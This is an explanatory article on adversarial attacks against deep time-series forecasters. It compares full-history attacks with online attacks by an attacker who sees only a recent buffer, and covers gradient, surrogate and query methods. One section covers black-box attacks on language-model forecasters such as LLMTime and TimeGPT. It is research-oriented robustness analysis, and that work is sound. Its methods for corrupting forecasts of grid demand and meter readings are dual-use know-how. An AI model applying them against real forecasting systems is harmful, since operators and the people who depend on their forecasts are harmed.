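# Adversarial attacks on time-series forecasters when the attacker sees only recent data

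## How forecasters read a stream, and what full-history attacks assume

Time-series forecasting uses a quantity's past values to predict its future ones, such as tomorrow's electricity demand, next week's gas price, or the number of days a hard disk has left. Deep neural networks now do much of this forecasting. Like the networks that classify images, they can produce large errors when someone makes small, deliberate changes to their input. These changes are called adversarial perturbations, and making them is called an adversarial attack.

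Most of the evidence on attacks against forecasters comes from full-history attacks, in which a researcher takes a complete recorded series, computes a damaging change for every input and measures how much worse the forecasts get. In an online attack, the attacker chooses each change as the readings arrive, using only the data so far. Earlier readings have already reached the forecaster, and later ones do not exist yet. The difference between the two settings is hard to measure because "full history" means several things at once.

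### From a window to a forecast

A deep forecaster is a function. Its input is the look-back window, the L most recent values of the series. Its output is an estimate of the next H values, and H is the horizon. With x(t) for the value at time t, f for the trained network and a hat for an estimate:

ŷ(t+1), …, ŷ(t+H) = f( x(t−L+1), …, x(t) )

Each x(t) can be a single number or a row of numbers, such as power, voltage and current. In *Adversarial Robustness of Deep State Space Models for Forecasting*, Anand and Pappas (2026) trained such a function on one customer's hourly electricity use with L = 84 and H = 12, so it takes three and a half days of data and forecasts the next half day. Its forecasts on test data were off by 6.53 per cent on average.

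When a new reading arrives an hour later, the window adds it and drops the oldest value, and the network forecasts again. *Temporally Unified Adversarial Perturbations for Time Series Forecasting* (Su, Bao and Zhang, 2026) sets the window length L and the horizon H both to 96, a standard benchmark choice. Each reading then appears in 96 consecutive windows, moving from the newest position to the oldest. A record of T values yields T − L − H + 1 pairs of window and outcome. The forecasts also overlap, so with a 12-hour horizon, twelve forecasts cover any given hour. Altering one reading therefore changes the input to L forecasts, and an attacker targeting a particular hour has up to H forecasts of it to corrupt.

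Alfeld, Zhu and Barford (2016), in *Data Poisoning Attacks against Autoregressive Models*, work through a small forecaster with L = 2. It predicts each day as 0.5 times the previous day's value minus 0.6 times the value of the day before that. With Monday at 1 and Tuesday at 2, Wednesday's forecast is 0.4. The forecaster then feeds 0.4 back in as if it were a reading, which gives −1 for Thursday and −0.74 for Friday. (Many deep networks skip this recursion and output all H values at once.) Raising Tuesday's value from 2 to 2.1 changes all three forecasts, to 0.45, −1.035 and about −0.79.

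### Access and budgets

A training-time attack, also called poisoning, corrupts the data from which a model learns. A test-time attack leaves the trained model alone and changes the values it reads when it forecasts. Papers do not always follow this distinction in their labels. Alfeld and colleagues have "data poisoning" in their title, but theirs is a test-time attack, because the forecaster uses a fixed model that the attacker already knows and the attacker alters only the values that go into it. On a stream, a test-time attack can also poison the model if the operator refits it on recent data, since that data will include the altered values.

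Attackers also differ in what they know about their target. *ReLATE+* (2025), a framework for detecting attacks on time-series classifiers, defines white-box access as full access to the model's architecture, parameters and gradients. Black-box attackers have none of these and rely on different substitutes. In *ReLATE+*, they use the model's observable outputs. Su and colleagues compute the changes on a surrogate model, the attacker's own stand-in for the target, and then apply them to the target. In *Optimal Attack against Autoregressive Models by Manipulating the Environment* (Chen and Zhu, 2019), the attacker watches the observations and the forecasts for an initial period without acting, then fits linear models of both the series and the forecaster to a rolling buffer of recent data.

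An attacker can get white-box access in ordinary ways. *Keep the Lights On, Keep the Lengths in Check* (2025), a study of attack detection for large energy-forecasting models, notes that the model may be public or the attacker may be an insider. An attacker can also work out the weights of a very simple model from its forecasts. In the two-day example, someone who sees the forecasts 0.4, −1 and −0.74, and who knows that Tuesday's value was 2 and that L = 2, has two equations for the two unknown weights and can solve them exactly.

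The perturbation budget, ε (epsilon), is the largest change the attacker may make to one value. It comes from work on images, where it has a physical meaning. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, point out that an 8-bit picture discards everything finer than 1/255 of its range, so a classifier should not react to changes smaller than that. Meter readings and prices have no such agreed threshold, and each forecasting paper uses its own. Su and colleagues allow a change of 10 per cent of each value, so a reading of zero cannot be changed. Alfeld and colleagues consider a cap per time step and also a cap on the total. One of their attackers runs a botnet that inflates a website's traffic figures, so she can add visits up to a daily limit but cannot remove real ones. Anand and Pappas drop ε and permit any change that does not make the operator's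 alarm go off more often than usual. They argue that real attackers worry more about detection than about the size of the change. They may well be right, but the increases in error reported across these papers are comparable only when the budgets match.

### Three gradient attacks

J(x, y) is the forecaster's error, usually the mean squared error, when its input is the window x and the true outcome is y. The gradient ∇ₓJ has one entry for each value in the window, which measures how fast the error grows as that value increases. The three standard attacks all use this gradient to increase the error.

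Goodfellow and colleagues introduced the fast gradient sign method, FGSM:

x′ = x + ε · sign( ∇ₓJ(x, y) )

The fast gradient sign method keeps only the sign of each gradient entry and moves every value by the full budget in the direction that increases the error, so it needs only one gradient computation. "Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" attributes the success of so crude a step to networks behaving nearly linearly over short distances. In a linear model with n inputs and weights of average size m, shifting each input by ε in the right direction moves the output by ε·m·n, so the combined effect grows with n even though no single change exceeds ε. In the two-day forecaster the weights are 0.5 and −0.6, so raising Tuesday by ε and lowering Monday by ε raises Wednesday's forecast by 1.1ε. An attacker who can change only Tuesday raises it by 0.5ε. The number of values an attacker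 can change matters much more with a window of 96 values, which is one reason to ask about it early.

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, repeated the step with a smaller stride α. After each step they cut back any value that had strayed more than ε from its original. This is the basic iterative method, BIM:

x⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾ = clip( x⁽ᵏ⁾ + α · sign( ∇ₓJ(x⁽ᵏ⁾, y) ) ), starting from x⁽⁰⁾ = x

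Because it recomputes the gradient as it goes, BIM can follow a curved error surface that a single long stride would overshoot.

Projected gradient descent, PGD, owes its standing as the default strong attack to Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*:

x⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾ = Π( x⁽ᵏ⁾ + α · sign( ∇ₓJ(x⁽ᵏ⁾, y) ) ), starting from a random point within the budget

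Π moves the result to the nearest permitted input. When the budget limits each value separately, this is the same as BIM's clipping, so the practical difference between PGD and BIM is PGD's random start. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around individual images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better than PGD. Their evidence came from handwritten digits and small photographs, so the conjecture applies to forecasters only by analogy.

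*Fre-CW* (2025), which proposes a targeted attack on forecasters, observes that most existing attacks on forecasting adapt methods from computer vision. When an image is attacked, all its pixels already exist and are equally open to change, none of them reappears in the next image, and the correct label is already settled. Applying the same formulas to a stream assumes that equivalent conditions hold there.

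### Five powers in one phrase

Kirman Tokgoz, Gungor and colleagues (2026) write in *INTARG* that most robustness studies on forecasting assume access to the full historical data. They call this assumption often unrealistic because operators keep such data in secure systems and an attacker on a live stream has no time to collect it all. They object mainly to how much data the attacker is assumed to read. In the usual experiment, the attacker also has four other capabilities, each independent of the others.

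An attacker who reads the whole series has every recorded value before choosing any change. The attack of Su and colleagues requires this because it chooses the change for each reading by adding up gradients from every window that contains it, including windows that end as much as L − 1 steps later. A single FGSM step uses only one window and the outcome that followed. Researchers also commonly scale a series to run from 0 to 1, and when they take the minimum and maximum from the entire record, the scaled inputs contain information from the future.

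By default, the three formulas change all L values in a window together. On a stream, the forecaster received L − 1 of those values at earlier steps. Under the rule of the immutable past, the attacker can change only the newest value unless they can get into the operator's storage, where the earlier ones are kept.

Treating windows as independent is a separate assumption from rewriting, though the two are easy to confuse. If FGSM is run separately on two neighbouring windows, it will usually change the same reading in two different ways, which a single tampered sensor could not do. Su and colleagues fix this by giving each reading one change in all its windows, but their attacker still uses later readings and outcomes to choose that change.

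All three gradients require knowledge of the true future because they measure error against the real outcome, y. An experimenter has y in the recorded data, but during a live forecast it has not happened yet. *Keep the Lights On, Keep the Lengths in Check* treats the true values as unavailable in practice and runs even its white-box attacks without them. An attack that does use future inputs and outcomes is clairvoyant and serves only as a reference point.

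White-box access means knowing the model, and it is the assumption least related to streams. An attacker can have a copy of a public model but see only the last hour of data, or have years of price history without knowing which network a bank runs on it.

### A typical full-history study

The study that Kirman Tokgoz and colleagues take as their baseline has all five. In *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Multivariate Time-Series Forecasting*, Krishan, Mohapatra and Sengupta (2024) attacked two networks with FGSM and BIM. The attacks changed the test inputs of trained models, although the abstract describes poisoning the inputs to the training process.

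The first network forecasts a household's power consumption using a long short-term memory network (LSTM), which processes its inputs in sequence. Krishan and colleagues averaged four years of minute-by-minute readings into some 1,400 daily values and scaled them to between 0 and 1. The network's root mean squared error (RMSE) on clean test data was 0.0764. With ε = 0.05, the error rose to 0.117 under FGSM and 0.1287 under BIM. With ε = 0.25, it reached 0.3746 and 0.4575, about five and six times the clean figure.

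They trained the second network on nine years of hard-disk sensor logs to predict the days until failure, with inputs scaled to between 0 and 255. Clean RMSE was 0.0715. Budgets up to 0.2 raised the error by less than 5 per cent, so they also tested budgets between 3 and 11. At 11 the error was 0.298 under FGSM and 0.3609 under BIM. Relative to the range of the data, the disk model is the more fragile of the two, because an ε of 11 is about 4 per cent of the disk data's range, whereas 0.25 is a quarter of the household data's.

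The headline results are average error increases of 248.17 per cent for electricity and 223 per cent for disks. Each figure averages over both attacks and all five budgets, so it depends heavily on which budgets were included. Krishan and colleagues describe the changes to the electricity inputs as almost imperceptible at every budget tested. That may be true at ε = 0.05, but it is harder to accept for a shift of a quarter of the whole range. They offer plots for readers to inspect by eye, but test results from a detector would have been more useful.

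Krishan and colleagues set the number of BIM iterations with a rule of thumb from image attacks. Kurakin and colleagues had used the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε, with ε measured in pixel levels and a step size of one level. Krishan and colleagues keep this rule but use a step size of 0.01 and measure ε in those steps. This gives about six iterations for the household data at ε = 0.05 and about 1,100 for the disk data at ε = 11.

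Krishan and colleagues assume an attacker who knows the model, because the attack uses the model's own gradient, and who knows the true outcome, which appears in the formula as y. The scaling uses the smallest and largest values in the data, and the attack runs over a recorded test set. Each input gets its own separately computed change, across all its values. The attack therefore formally assumes all five powers, but two of them make no difference in the household experiment, where the selected network has a look-back window of a single day. Windows of length one do not overlap, so contradictory changes cannot arise, and changing "every value in the window" means changing only the newest day's readings. The attacker therefore does not rewrite the past in this experiment, and any unrealism in the result comes from its knowledge of the outcome and the model.

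Longer windows made the household network less accurate on clean data, with an RMSE of 0.3181 for three days and 0.549 for fifteen. Even without an attack, the three-day model was less accurate than the one-day model under FGSM at ε = 0.2. The household network is therefore a poor guide to forecasters that rely on a long window. The disk network reads five days, so being able to rewrite older values could matter there. If a day appears in more than one input, the formula does not require its values to be changed the same way in each.

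Other studies remove different powers from the attacker. In the table, a tick means that the study's attacker has the power, and a question mark means that the paper doesn't specify whether it does.

| Study | Reads whole series | Rewrites whole window | Treats windows as independent | Knows true future | Knows model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krishan and colleagues | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Alfeld and colleagues | ✓ | ✓ | | | ✓ |
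| Chen and Zhu, white-box | | | | | ✓ |
| Chen and Zhu, black-box | | | | | |
| Su and colleagues, white-box | ✓ | ✓ | | ✓ | ✓ |
| Su and colleagues, surrogate | ✓ | ✓ | | ✓ | |
| Anand and Pappas | ✓ | ✓ | | ✓ | ✓ |
| Kirman Tokgoz and colleagues | | ? | ? | ? | ✓ |

Alfeld and colleagues study one forecast from one window, so their attack doesn't have to be consistent between windows. Their attacker doesn't need the true future because she pulls the forecast towards her own target. The table's ticks for Anand and Pappas are based on their worst-case problem, in which the attacker adds a single signal to the stream but chooses all of it at once, over a complete record, to maximise error against the values that actually followed. They also build attacks for an adversary without access to the forecaster.

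The rows for Chen and Zhu have the fewest entries. Unlike the others, their attacker intervenes in the process that generates the series, so later true values depend on the altered ones. Even in the white-box case, where the attacker knows the equations of that process, it must act before it knows the random part of the next step.

The question marks are for the paper by Kirman Tokgoz and colleagues, the only one that aims to treat streams realistically. The researchers state that their attacker sees a bounded buffer and knows the model. They do not say whether the attacker changes only the incoming value or the whole window, or which outcome the attacker uses in place of y when computing the gradient.

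### Why seeing everything first cannot hurt

Alfeld and colleagues distinguish two settings for their attacker, Alice. In the first, "cooking the books", she can misreport past values, so she sees every input before she changes any. In the second, the online setting, she must decide how to change each value before the next one exists, and she cannot revise that change later. They solve the first setting and leave the second to future work, noting that Alice's best online attack can do no better than her best attack in the first setting.

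The reasoning takes only a few lines. An online plan is a rule that names a change for each time step on the basis of the values seen up to then. Someone who has seen the complete series can follow any such rule as well. She works through the series in order, ignores what she knows about later values, and ends up with the same changes and the same damage. Her options therefore include every online plan, plus all the plans that use later values. The best choice from a longer list is at least as good as the best choice from a shorter one:

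damage of the best online attack ≤ damage of the best attack that sees everything first

This holds for each individual series, and so on average too.

The two-day forecaster shows how an attacker who sees the full history can do better than one who attacks online. Suppose Alice wants Wednesday's forecast to be exactly 0 and may change each day's value by at most 0.4. The true values are 1 on Monday and 2 on Tuesday, and the untouched forecast is 0.4. If she sees both values before changing either, she can raise Monday by a third and lower Tuesday by 0.4, which makes the forecast 0.5 × 1.6 − 0.6 × 1.333 = 0. Online, she has to change Monday before she sees Tuesday. If she expects Tuesday to be 0, she predicts a forecast of −0.6 and lowers Monday by the full 0.4 to raise it. When Tuesday turns out to be 2, the best she can do is lower it by 0.4, and the forecast is 0.5 × 1.6 − 0.6 × 0.6 =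 0.44. She has made the largest allowed change on both days, and the forecast is further from 0 than if she had changed nothing.

The gap disappears if Alice instead just wants Wednesday's forecast to be as high as possible. She lowers Monday and raises Tuesday by the full amount, whatever the values are. The weights of a linear model are fixed, so knowing future values doesn't help her. The inequality gives the direction of the difference but not its size, which depends on the goal, the model and how well the attacker can guess what comes next. Chen and Zhu later solved the online problem that Alfeld and colleagues had set aside. Their solution applies to linear series and forecasters and uses a standard tool of control theory.

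The argument compares the best full-history attack with the best online attack. FGSM, BIM and PGD are not guaranteed to find the best attack on a deep network, so a well-designed online attack may beat a poor full-history one in an experiment without contradicting the argument. Alfeld and colleagues show that seeing every value in advance does not guarantee the best attack. Their optimal attack clearly outperforms two baselines that have the same access. One baseline tries a hundred random changes and keeps the best. The other, called Greedy, optimises the newest value first and then works backwards through the older ones. Greedy is not an online attack, because it returns to values that a stream would already have delivered.

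The argument that an attacker who sees more can do at least as much damage also requires equal budgets and equal write access, and published comparisons often lack equal write access. Suppose one attacker breaks into the operator's office on Tuesday evening. He can read the complete record but can change only Tuesday's value, because Monday's is in a locked archive. With a budget of ε, he can raise Wednesday's forecast by 0.5ε. A second attacker has had access to the meter since Monday morning. She doesn't know any values in advance, but she can change each one as it arrives, and with the same budget she raises the forecast by 1.1ε. She does more than twice the damage despite seeing less. The argument doesn't apply here because her attack requires changing Monday's value, which he can't do.

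Usually, the full-history attacker can change more values than the online attacker. A full-history attack rewrites all 96 values in a window, while an online attack changes only the newest one and does less harm. The best full-history attack is still at least as harmful as the best online attack, because the full-history attacker has every option the online one has. But the gap between them doesn't measure only the effect of not knowing the future. Part of it, possibly most, comes from changing one value instead of 96. Attacking each window independently widens the gap further. A reading that appears in 96 windows can then receive 96 different changes, each within ε, so the full-history attacker has far more choices under the same nominal budget. To isolate the effect of foresight, a tester has to let both attackers change the same values and vary only what they can see.

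### Which limits hold in which setting

How much an attacker can read depends on who holds the data. Alfeld and colleagues downloaded US natural gas prices for 2014 from a public source and fitted a forecaster with L = 5 and H = 10. One attacker wanted two sharp rises in the ten-day forecast and another wanted two sharp dips, each on a small total budget. The upward attacker came very close to the best result that the model could produce, and the downward one achieved its second dip but largely missed the first. Every trader has the price history, so hiding it would not have protected the forecaster, and it would be strange to assume that an attacker sees only a short buffer. That assumption is sensible for a household's meter readings, because the utility holds them privately and somebody who taps the connection today starts with today's data.

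The order of time limits most attackers, including those with a long history. A trader with forty years of prices still lacks next week's and cannot alter a settlement price that the exchange has already published. Most of the attackers whom Alfeld and colleagues imagine have the same limits. The botnet can fake page visits today but cannot add them to yesterday's count. The paper-mill owner, who switches on heaters to distort a forecast of electricity demand, cannot add load to a day that is over. In the mathematical formulation, both nevertheless see all the inputs before choosing any change, so the computed attack is an upper bound on what they could achieve. It is exact only for someone who submits or stores the past values and can later falsify them. Such people exist, and there are more of them when a forecaster rereads its window from a database with weak access controls. Even they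 have to guess the outcome they are trying to make the forecaster miss.

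## Seeing only a recent buffer: what the attacker can and cannot reconstruct

An attacker who taps a household's meter connection on Monday morning starts with no past readings. By Friday morning she has 96 hourly values, and if the utility's forecaster reads four days at a time, she has everything that goes into its next forecast. How much the missing history limits her depends mainly on the length of her buffer, B, relative to the look-back window, L.

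### When the buffer covers the window

A forecaster with a fixed window uses only the last L values. If B is at least L, the attacker's buffer contains all of them. Two series with the same last L values produce the same forecast, the same gradient and the same answer to any query, even if their earlier values differ. An attacker with four days of readings therefore computes the same FGSM step as one with forty years, provided they use the same model and the same stand-in for the outcome.

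The buffer must contain every input the forecaster uses. That includes any second channel, such as outdoor temperature, which may not pass through the meter's connection. The attacker must also clean and scale the values as the operator does. Only the scaling can require data older than the buffer.

Kirman Tokgoz and colleagues built their online attack around a bounded buffer, but the buffer length B has to be larger than the window length L because the buffer also supplies the forecaster's training data. They cut its first three quarters into windows, pair each window with the value that followed it, and train the forecaster on those pairs. Their attacker works with the same buffer and knows the model, so the limit does not affect the gradient it can compute. The researchers give no values for B or L and do not compare buffer sizes, so we don't know how a shorter buffer would affect the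 attack.

One justification given for the limit is memory and storage. That is hard to accept for ordinary meter data, since a month of hourly readings is only 720 numbers. An attacker who has just started collecting readings does have a short buffer, but it grows with every reading until it covers the window.

### When part of the window is missing

If B is smaller than L, the attacker has to guess the oldest L − B values. How much a bad guess matters depends on her goal. Take the two-day forecaster again, with its weights of 0.5 and −0.6, and let the attacker see Tuesday's 2 but not Monday's 1. As before, she can push Wednesday's forecast as high as possible without knowing the data, but she needs Monday's value to make the forecast exactly 0. Suppose she guesses that Monday was 2. She then expects a forecast of −0.2 and raises Tuesday by 0.4 to correct it. The real forecast goes from 0.4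 to 0.6, further from her target.

In a deep network, even an attacker who only wants to raise the forecast has to guess, because the effect of changing a recent value depends on older values the attacker can't see. A careful attacker would fill in the missing values in several plausible ways, compute the gradient for each version, and change only the recent values whose gradients have the same sign in most versions.

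The recent values the attacker can see are usually the ones most worth changing. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Are Time-Series Foundation Models Deployment-Ready?*, attacked six pretrained forecasters, which are models trained on a large collection of series from many fields so that users can apply them to a new series without further training. For each input, the researchers picked out the 25 positions with the largest gradients, and positions close to the forecast came up most often. One model, Moirai, was also sensitive at fixed positions further back, possibly because it reads its input in blocks.

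Pretrained forecasters also make a gap more likely, because many take long windows as input. When Zhang and colleagues lengthened the window from 128 to 512 values, forecasts on clean data improved, but the error under a PGD attack grew more than sevenfold. This result doesn't isolate the effect of length, because the attacker could change half the window in both cases, so the number of values it could change also rose, from 64 to 256. An attacker with a buffer of 128 values would have seen all of the shorter window but only a quarter of the longer one.

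### Three buffers and a weekly pattern

Suppose an operator forecasts hourly electricity demand 24 hours ahead with L = 96. Demand averages 100 units on working days and 70 at weekends. The operator runs the forecast for Tuesday at midnight at the end of Monday, so the window holds Friday through Monday.

| Buffer | Part of the window in view | Earlier Tuesdays in view | Complete windows with a known outcome |
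|---|---|---|---|
| 48 hours | half | 0 | 0 |
| 96 hours | all | 0 | 0 |
| 720 hours | all | 4 | 601 |

With 48 hours, the attacker has Sunday and Monday. If she fills the gap by repeating those two days, she gives Friday the demand of a Sunday and Saturday the demand of a Monday, and both are wrong by 30 units. A forecaster that simply averages its window would still give the same forecast as with the real data, because the two errors cancel. But a network that has learned to infer the day of the week from the order of high and low days would receive what looks like a different week. The attacker can avoid the mistake if she has a calendar and knows that people use electricity differently on weekdays and weekends, because she can then copy Monday into Friday and Sunday into Saturday.

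With a 96-hour buffer, the attacker can reproduce the forecaster's input exactly. Neither her buffer nor the input window includes a Tuesday. What the network has learned about Tuesdays is in its weights, which the operator trained on years of data. An attacker who knows the model benefits from that history without seeing any of it, so the extra 624 hours in the largest buffer add nothing to tonight's gradient. An attacker who doesn't know the model needs a substitute for what the weights contain, and the longer buffer helps provide it.

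### A state older than any buffer

The comparison of B with L breaks down when a forecaster has no fixed window. A recurrent network reads values one at a time and keeps a running summary, its hidden state, which it updates at each step:

s(t) = g( s(t−1), x(t) )

If the operator resets s at the start of every window, the network behaves like any other model with a fixed L. If the operator instead carries s over between forecasts, s depends on every value since the last reset, and a buffer that starts after that reset may not be enough to reproduce it.

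An attacker who knows the weights can still start from a state of zero and run the network through her buffer. Her copy's state converges on the real one at a speed that depends on how quickly the influence of earlier inputs fades. In the simplest linear case, s(t) = a·s(t−1) + x(t), each step multiplies the error in the starting state by a. With a = 0.9, a 48-hour buffer leaves 0.6 per cent of the error. With a = 0.99, the same buffer leaves 62 per cent and a 96-hour buffer leaves 38 per cent. Reducing the error below a tenth of a per cent then takes a buffer of about 720 hours. An LSTM has no single value of a because its decay rate changes with its input. An attacker who can query the operator's live system doesn't need to reconstruct the state, but every query may change the state she is trying to study.

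The recurrent forecasters in the attack studies described so far carry no state over from earlier data. SegRNN, one of the four models that Su and colleagues attacked, reads a fixed window of 96 values, and the LSTM that Krishan and colleagues used for household power reads a single day. There appears to be no published experiment on how much a carried-over state protects a forecaster.

### What older data are still worth

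Most networks receive scaled values, and the scaling constants often come from the operator's training data. Suppose those data had a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20, while the attacker's buffer covers a quiet summer week with a mean of 80 and a standard deviation of 10. A reading of 90 enters the real network as −0.5. If the attacker scales it with her own constants, it enters her copy as +1, and she computes the gradient at the wrong input. She also gets the limit on her changes wrong. *Fre-CW* caps each change at 0.25 in scaled units, which would be 5 units of demand with the operator's constants and 2.5 with hers.

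Kirman Tokgoz and colleagues take the minimum and maximum from the initial buffer, so an attacker who arrives after those values have left the buffer cannot recover these constants from it. An attacker who steals the model file, however, may well find them stored with it. The problem also disappears with many pretrained forecasters. Four of the six that Zhang and colleagues tested rescale each window by its own statistics and undo the rescaling in the forecast, so an attacker whose buffer covers the window can compute the constants.

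Older data also help an attacker judge whether a moment is unusual. Kirman Tokgoz and colleagues have the forecaster give a range with every forecast, and their attacker compares the width of the current range with a rolling record of recent widths. To attack about one step in ten, it acts when the current width is at or above the 90th percentile of that record. If the record covers only the last four days and widths follow a weekly pattern, Monday's rush hour can reach the threshold just because it follows a weekend. A month of widths would include earlier Mondays, so an ordinary Monday would no longer stand out.

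### Surrogates

An attacker without the model can use a transfer attack, which relies on a surrogate and sends the target no queries, or a query attack, which probes the target and adapts to its outputs (*Defense That Attacks*, 2025).

Transfer works because models trained for the same task can have similar gradients, so a change to the input that increases one model's error often increases another's. *GENADA* (2026), a framework for attacking time-series classifiers, advises training the surrogate on the target's own training set, ideally with a similar architecture and settings. An attacker with only a short buffer can copy the architecture if she can find out what it is, but she doesn't have the full training set.

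The 96-hour buffer contains tonight's input exactly but no training pairs, because a pair needs a full window and the outcome that followed. The 720-hour buffer gives 601 pairs at a 24-hour horizon, but neighbouring pairs are almost identical, and only six fit into the month without overlapping. By comparison, an operator training on ETTh1, a standard hourly benchmark recorded from an electricity transformer, would have 8,545 training windows, according to *Fre-CW*.

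A simpler surrogate needs less data. A linear model that predicts one step ahead from 96 values has 96 weights, and a buffer of B hourly values supplies B − 96 training pairs, so the attacker needs at least 192 hours of data to have as many equations as unknowns. Chen and Zhu's black-box attacker fitted linear models to a rolling buffer. If the attacker can also see the operator's forecasts, she does better to train the surrogate on those than on the outcomes, because she wants to copy the target model, including its mistakes.

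Attacks do much less damage when they are computed on a different model from the target, even if both models were trained on the same data. Su and colleagues trained their four forecasters on the same 70 per cent of each record. On electricity data, attacks using the target's own gradients raised squared error by about 26 per cent on average, while attacks using another model's gradients raised it by 8 per cent. A surrogate trained on a month of readings would presumably do worse, but they didn't test this.

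Pretrained forecasters can forecast a new series from a single window, so an attacker with little data could use one as a ready-made surrogate. This seems to be untested in published work, as searches found no experiment that computes a change on Chronos, TimesFM or TimeGPT and applies it to a different forecaster. *Attack Detection using Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) uses the same ability for defence. It applies Google's TimesFM to the sensor readings of an industrial plant, without training the model on the plant's data, and large departures from the forecast can point to an attack.

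Attacks crafted on TimesFM may not transfer well to other forecasters. When Zhang and colleagues attacked TimesFM with PGD, the added error was between 15 and 49 times the clean error, depending on the data set. For the three other models on which PGD could run, it was less than twice the clean error. Much of what PGD exploits in TimesFM may therefore be specific to that model. Chronos converts values into discrete tokens, so standard gradient attacks don't run on it. TimesFM also forecasts each channel separately, so it would be a poor guide to a target that relies on relationships between channels.

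Attackers may not need a surrogate if operators use these models unchanged. Zhang and colleagues ran the officially released versions with their weights frozen, and anyone can download the same files. If the operator's model is one of these and rescales each window separately, an attacker whose buffer covers the window can repeat the whole calculation, including the gradient, with no other local data. This seems a more serious risk than transfer. It doesn't apply to TimeGPT, whose developer offers it as a service without releasing the weights.

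### Queries

Zhang and colleagues also tested two attacks that use only a model's outputs. Zeroth-order optimisation, or ZOO, measures the gradient by trial. It raises one value by a small amount h, then lowers the same value by h, and compares the errors J of the two forecasts:

∂J/∂xᵢ ≈ [ J(x with xᵢ + h) − J(x with xᵢ − h) ] / 2h

A full gradient takes 2L queries, which is 256 for a window of 128 values. The limit of 500 queries therefore allowed fewer than two full gradients, which may explain why ZOO was the weakest attack in the study.

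The other attack, SimBA (short for "simple black-box attack"), tries small patterns on the window instead of estimating a gradient. It adds a pattern and keeps it if the error grows. Otherwise, it tries subtracting the pattern before moving on to another. Each pattern takes one or two queries. Wavelets, which change a short run of neighbouring values together, did more damage than patterns that change one value at a time.

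On electricity data, SimBA raised the error of TimesFM by 145 per cent and that of TimeMoE by 37 per cent, but it raised the error of Chronos and Moirai by only 5 or 6 per cent and had no measurable effect on UniTS. These figures are averages over generous budgets, which capped the change to each value at between a quarter of the input's variance and all of it. For data with a variance of one, the largest cap is a full standard deviation. An attacker who doesn't know the model is not always worse off. SimBA did more damage to TimeMoE than PGD did on all eight data sets, although PGD had access to the model's internals. TimeMoE sends each input through a selection of specialised sub-networks, and the researchers suspect that this switching disrupts the gradient PGD relies on.

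The attacker can also make queries in advance. In *Learn from Adversarial Examples*, Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2025) train a model to imitate the changes made by nVITA, a query attack that alters only a few values in each window. They report damage comparable to nVITA's with far fewer queries to the target, and some success against other forecasters. The attacker still has to collect the first batch of examples, so the method suits someone who has had access to the connection for a while.

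### An attack on language-model forecasters

Liu, Jiang and colleagues, in *Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models for Time Series Forecasting* (2024; published at AISTATS 2025), assume an attacker similar to the one with a 96-hour buffer. The attacker can query the model but has no training data, no access to the model's internals and no knowledge of the true future. The forecaster reads 96 values and predicts 48.

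Without the true outcome, the attacker needs something else to measure error against. Liu and colleagues first consider the model's own clean forecast, then choose random noise instead. They draw this target, z, from a normal distribution with the mean and standard deviation of the input window, so the attacker needs no future values and none from before the window. The attack tries to pull the forecast towards z, which would destroy any pattern in the forecast.

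They estimate the gradient from two outputs of the model, one for the clean window x and one for the window plus a small random signal θ:

ĝ = [ J( f(x+θ), z ) − J( f(x), z ) ] / θ

J is the distance between the forecast and the target. The top of the fraction is a single number, while θ has one entry for each of the 96 values, so the division happens entry by entry. The attack then takes an FGSM step, using the signs of ĝ. (The paper adds ε·sign(ĝ) to the window. To bring the forecast closer to the target, one would have to subtract it, so this is probably a slip in the notation.)

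Because the attack uses only the signs of the estimated gradient, a single estimate amounts to drawing a random pattern of pluses and minuses and using two outputs to choose between that pattern and its opposite. In a linear forecaster with 96 weights of equal size, the better of the two moves the forecast about a twelfth as far, on average, as the signs of the true gradient would. Averaging over more random signals improves the estimate, but each additional signal requires one more query. Liu and colleagues don't state how many queries they used, so it is difficult to say how well the attack would work under a strict limit.

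They tested it on two hourly records from electricity transformers (ETTh1 and ETTh2), hourly traffic in Istanbul, weather measurements and daily exchange rates. Among the targets were LLMTime, which writes a series out as digits and asks a general language model to continue it, and TimeGPT. The language models behind LLMTime were GPT-3.5, GPT-4, LLaMa 2 and Mistral, all of which newer models have since overtaken. For comparison, the researchers included two smaller networks trained on each data set, iTransformer and TimesNet. The budget was 2 per cent of the data set's mean value. A selection of the mean squared errors shows how uneven the results are:

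| Forecaster and data | Clean | Random noise of the same size | Attack | Increase under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMTime with GPT-4, Istanbul traffic | 0.805 | 0.883 | 1.417 | 76% |
| LLMTime with GPT-4, ETTh1 | 0.071 | 0.076 | 0.083 | 17% |
| TimeGPT, exchange rates | 0.256 | 0.329 | 0.578 | 126% |
| TimeGPT, ETTh1 | 0.059 | 0.059 | 0.060 | 2% |
| iTransformer, exchange rates | 0.034 | 0.044 | 0.049 | 44% |
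| TimesNet, exchange rates | 0.056 | 0.065 | 0.062 | 11% |

In most of Liu and colleagues' results, the attack did much more harm than random noise. They conclude that this holds across all models and data sets, but in 4 of the 40 combinations of model and data the noise raised the squared error more. They also conclude that forecasters based on language models are less robust than the smaller networks, but on ETTh1 TimeGPT lost less accuracy than either of the smaller networks. The experiment does show that an attacker with only the current window and some queries can do serious damage in some cases. However, like most full-history attacks, this one changes the whole window.

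### A few queries per time step

A limit on queries only works if the attacker must query the forecaster through the operator. If the forecaster is a public service such as TimeGPT, she can open her own account, submit copies of the window and pay for as many forecasts as she likes without the operator seeing. She needs to use the same settings as the operator. If the forecaster is a language model that samples its output at random, two forecasts of the same window can differ, which adds noise to any estimate based on the difference between forecasts.

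Suppose the attacker can query a private forecaster four times an hour. Measuring the full gradient of a 96-value window with ZOO takes 192 queries, or 48 hours, and by then new readings have replaced half the window. With SimBA, she could test two to four patterns an hour. With the method of Liu and colleagues, she could spend one query on the clean window and three on random signals. She would do better to train a surrogate on the forecaster's answers over several weeks, which again makes older data valuable.

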